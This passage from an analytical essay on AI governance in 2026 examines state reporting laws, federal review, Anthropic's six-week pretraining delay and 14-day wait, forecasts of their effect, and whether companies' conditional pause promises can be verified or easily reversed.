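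Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. It does not have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see them. This gives one state office information about models held in reserve, and everyone else has to rely on that office.

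Reporting deadlines help only if the developer notices the incident. Anthropic missed the break-in when it first searched its records, so no deadline would have brought it to light sooner.

Audits could fill part of this gap, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require them every year. But Anthropic went through four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so the results for any one model will soon be out of date. An annual auditor would do better to examine how the company decides what is safe.

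The federal framework gives officials the earliest look at unreleased models, but outsiders know the least about it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. The June executive order explicitly did not authorise a compulsory licence, but Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that developers need the government's approval anyway. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch.

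Conner's interpretation is convincing, since a request is harder to refuse two weeks after the government has forced a competitor's models offline. The arrangement may even worry foreign governments, because it lets Washington secretly examine the most powerful American models before anyone else does.

Amodei has proposed federal rules that would go further than the state laws. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They are the industry's closest equivalent to resident inspectors, and they could check claims about internal models that system cards cannot settle. Until a law requires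 this access, however, the company can end it.

### The training delay of November 2026

The same essay, published on 30 November, contained the most concrete pledge to slow down that a leading developer had made. Anthropic was delaying the *pretraining* of its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

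Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could halve that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how much waiting would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates it. On that estimate, 17 days of waiting would delay dangerous capabilities by about one day.

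The two figures measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, so its staff could keep improving their methods and existing models, then start the postponed run with better ideas. A six-week gap in the release schedule might therefore affect customers a good deal while barely changing the date on which a dangerous model first exists. The smaller figure is the relevant one for judging how much safer the delay made anyone, though it depends on a model of AI progress that nobody has been able to test.

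The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. The rise may have had other causes, especially since a spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay to Mills six days earlier. Still, outsiders cannot point to a loss of market value that day as part of the company's sacrifice.

The delay is also better evidence of Anthropic's carefulness than of its ultimate aims. A company that secretly wanted to dominate its rivals would benefit from better security and alignment just as a benign one would, because it would want to stop rivals from stealing its weights and want its models to obey it. A careless company would be less likely to spend six weeks on them. The delay should therefore somewhat reassure anyone who mainly worries about recklessness, but a government that fears what the United States might do with a well-secured, obedient model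 has no reason to be reassured.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is reasonable to hope for in a company with thousands of staff, but the employee would need to know the original schedule.

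Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an easier disclosure to check, in which companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor verifies the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it spends on making its models more capable from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and gives more to customers and safety research. If the company instead paused pretraining but used the same chips for other capability research, the reported share would stay at 64 per cent, and readers could see that little had changed. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

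Amodei also made a smaller promise. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model and found that Anthropic's wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait may have more effect than the longer training delay because the company would repeat it with every new model. The effect is still limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

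| Pledge | What it costs Anthropic | How easily Anthropic could reverse it | Who could catch a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos Preview from general release | Sales to the public | At once, by putting the model on sale | Anyone |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of its lead, but perhaps only 2 to 3 days of progress towards dangerous capabilities | At once, and it ends by itself | Staff and embedded evaluators |
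| Waiting 14 days before using new models in capability research | Weeks of progress, if it continues | At once, since it is an experiment | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | By ending their access | The evaluators |
| Stopping if safe AI proves impossible | Potentially the whole business | By never deciding that the condition holds | Nobody outside could be sure |

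Every pledge in the table is easy to reverse, and the most expensive one is the hardest to check. Evaluator access differs from the other pledges because a company that wanted to break one of those quietly would have to deceive the evaluators or end their access, and ending it would itself be a warning.

### Promises to pause under certain conditions

Anthropic made a stronger promise than the November delay in its safety policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it softened that policy by adding an exception for cases where a competitor was level or ahead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

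There is a sensible argument for such exceptions, because a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may leave the careless one ahead. But they release the company from its promise just when keeping it would start to put the company at a disadvantage. If leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei writes, a competitor will nearly always have a comparable model or be about to release one.

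Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway, although no rule clearly required it to, so outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the revised policy. OpenAI also paused some training without having promised to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary slowdown in the summer was a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

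In June Anthropic suggested that several companies pause together. According to Fudan University's summary of the reasoning, a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the leading developers in several countries would all have to stop under the same conditions and would need a way to verify that they had. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that this was a genuine call to slow down and thinks Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead".

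A company risks little by promising to pause only if every other developer does, when the others are unlikely to all agree. If each of four other developers had an 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance of all four joining would be about 41 per cent. The promise resembles Tennenholtz's program, which shares only with a copy of itself, but companies can't read each other's plans. Without a way to check, a company that wanted a joint pause and one that only wanted credit for suggesting it would behave the same way.

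Amodei has promised to stop if he ever comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, with no exception for what competitors do. The promise depends on Anthropic's judgement of itself, after it has raised $81 billion from investors who expect it to continue.
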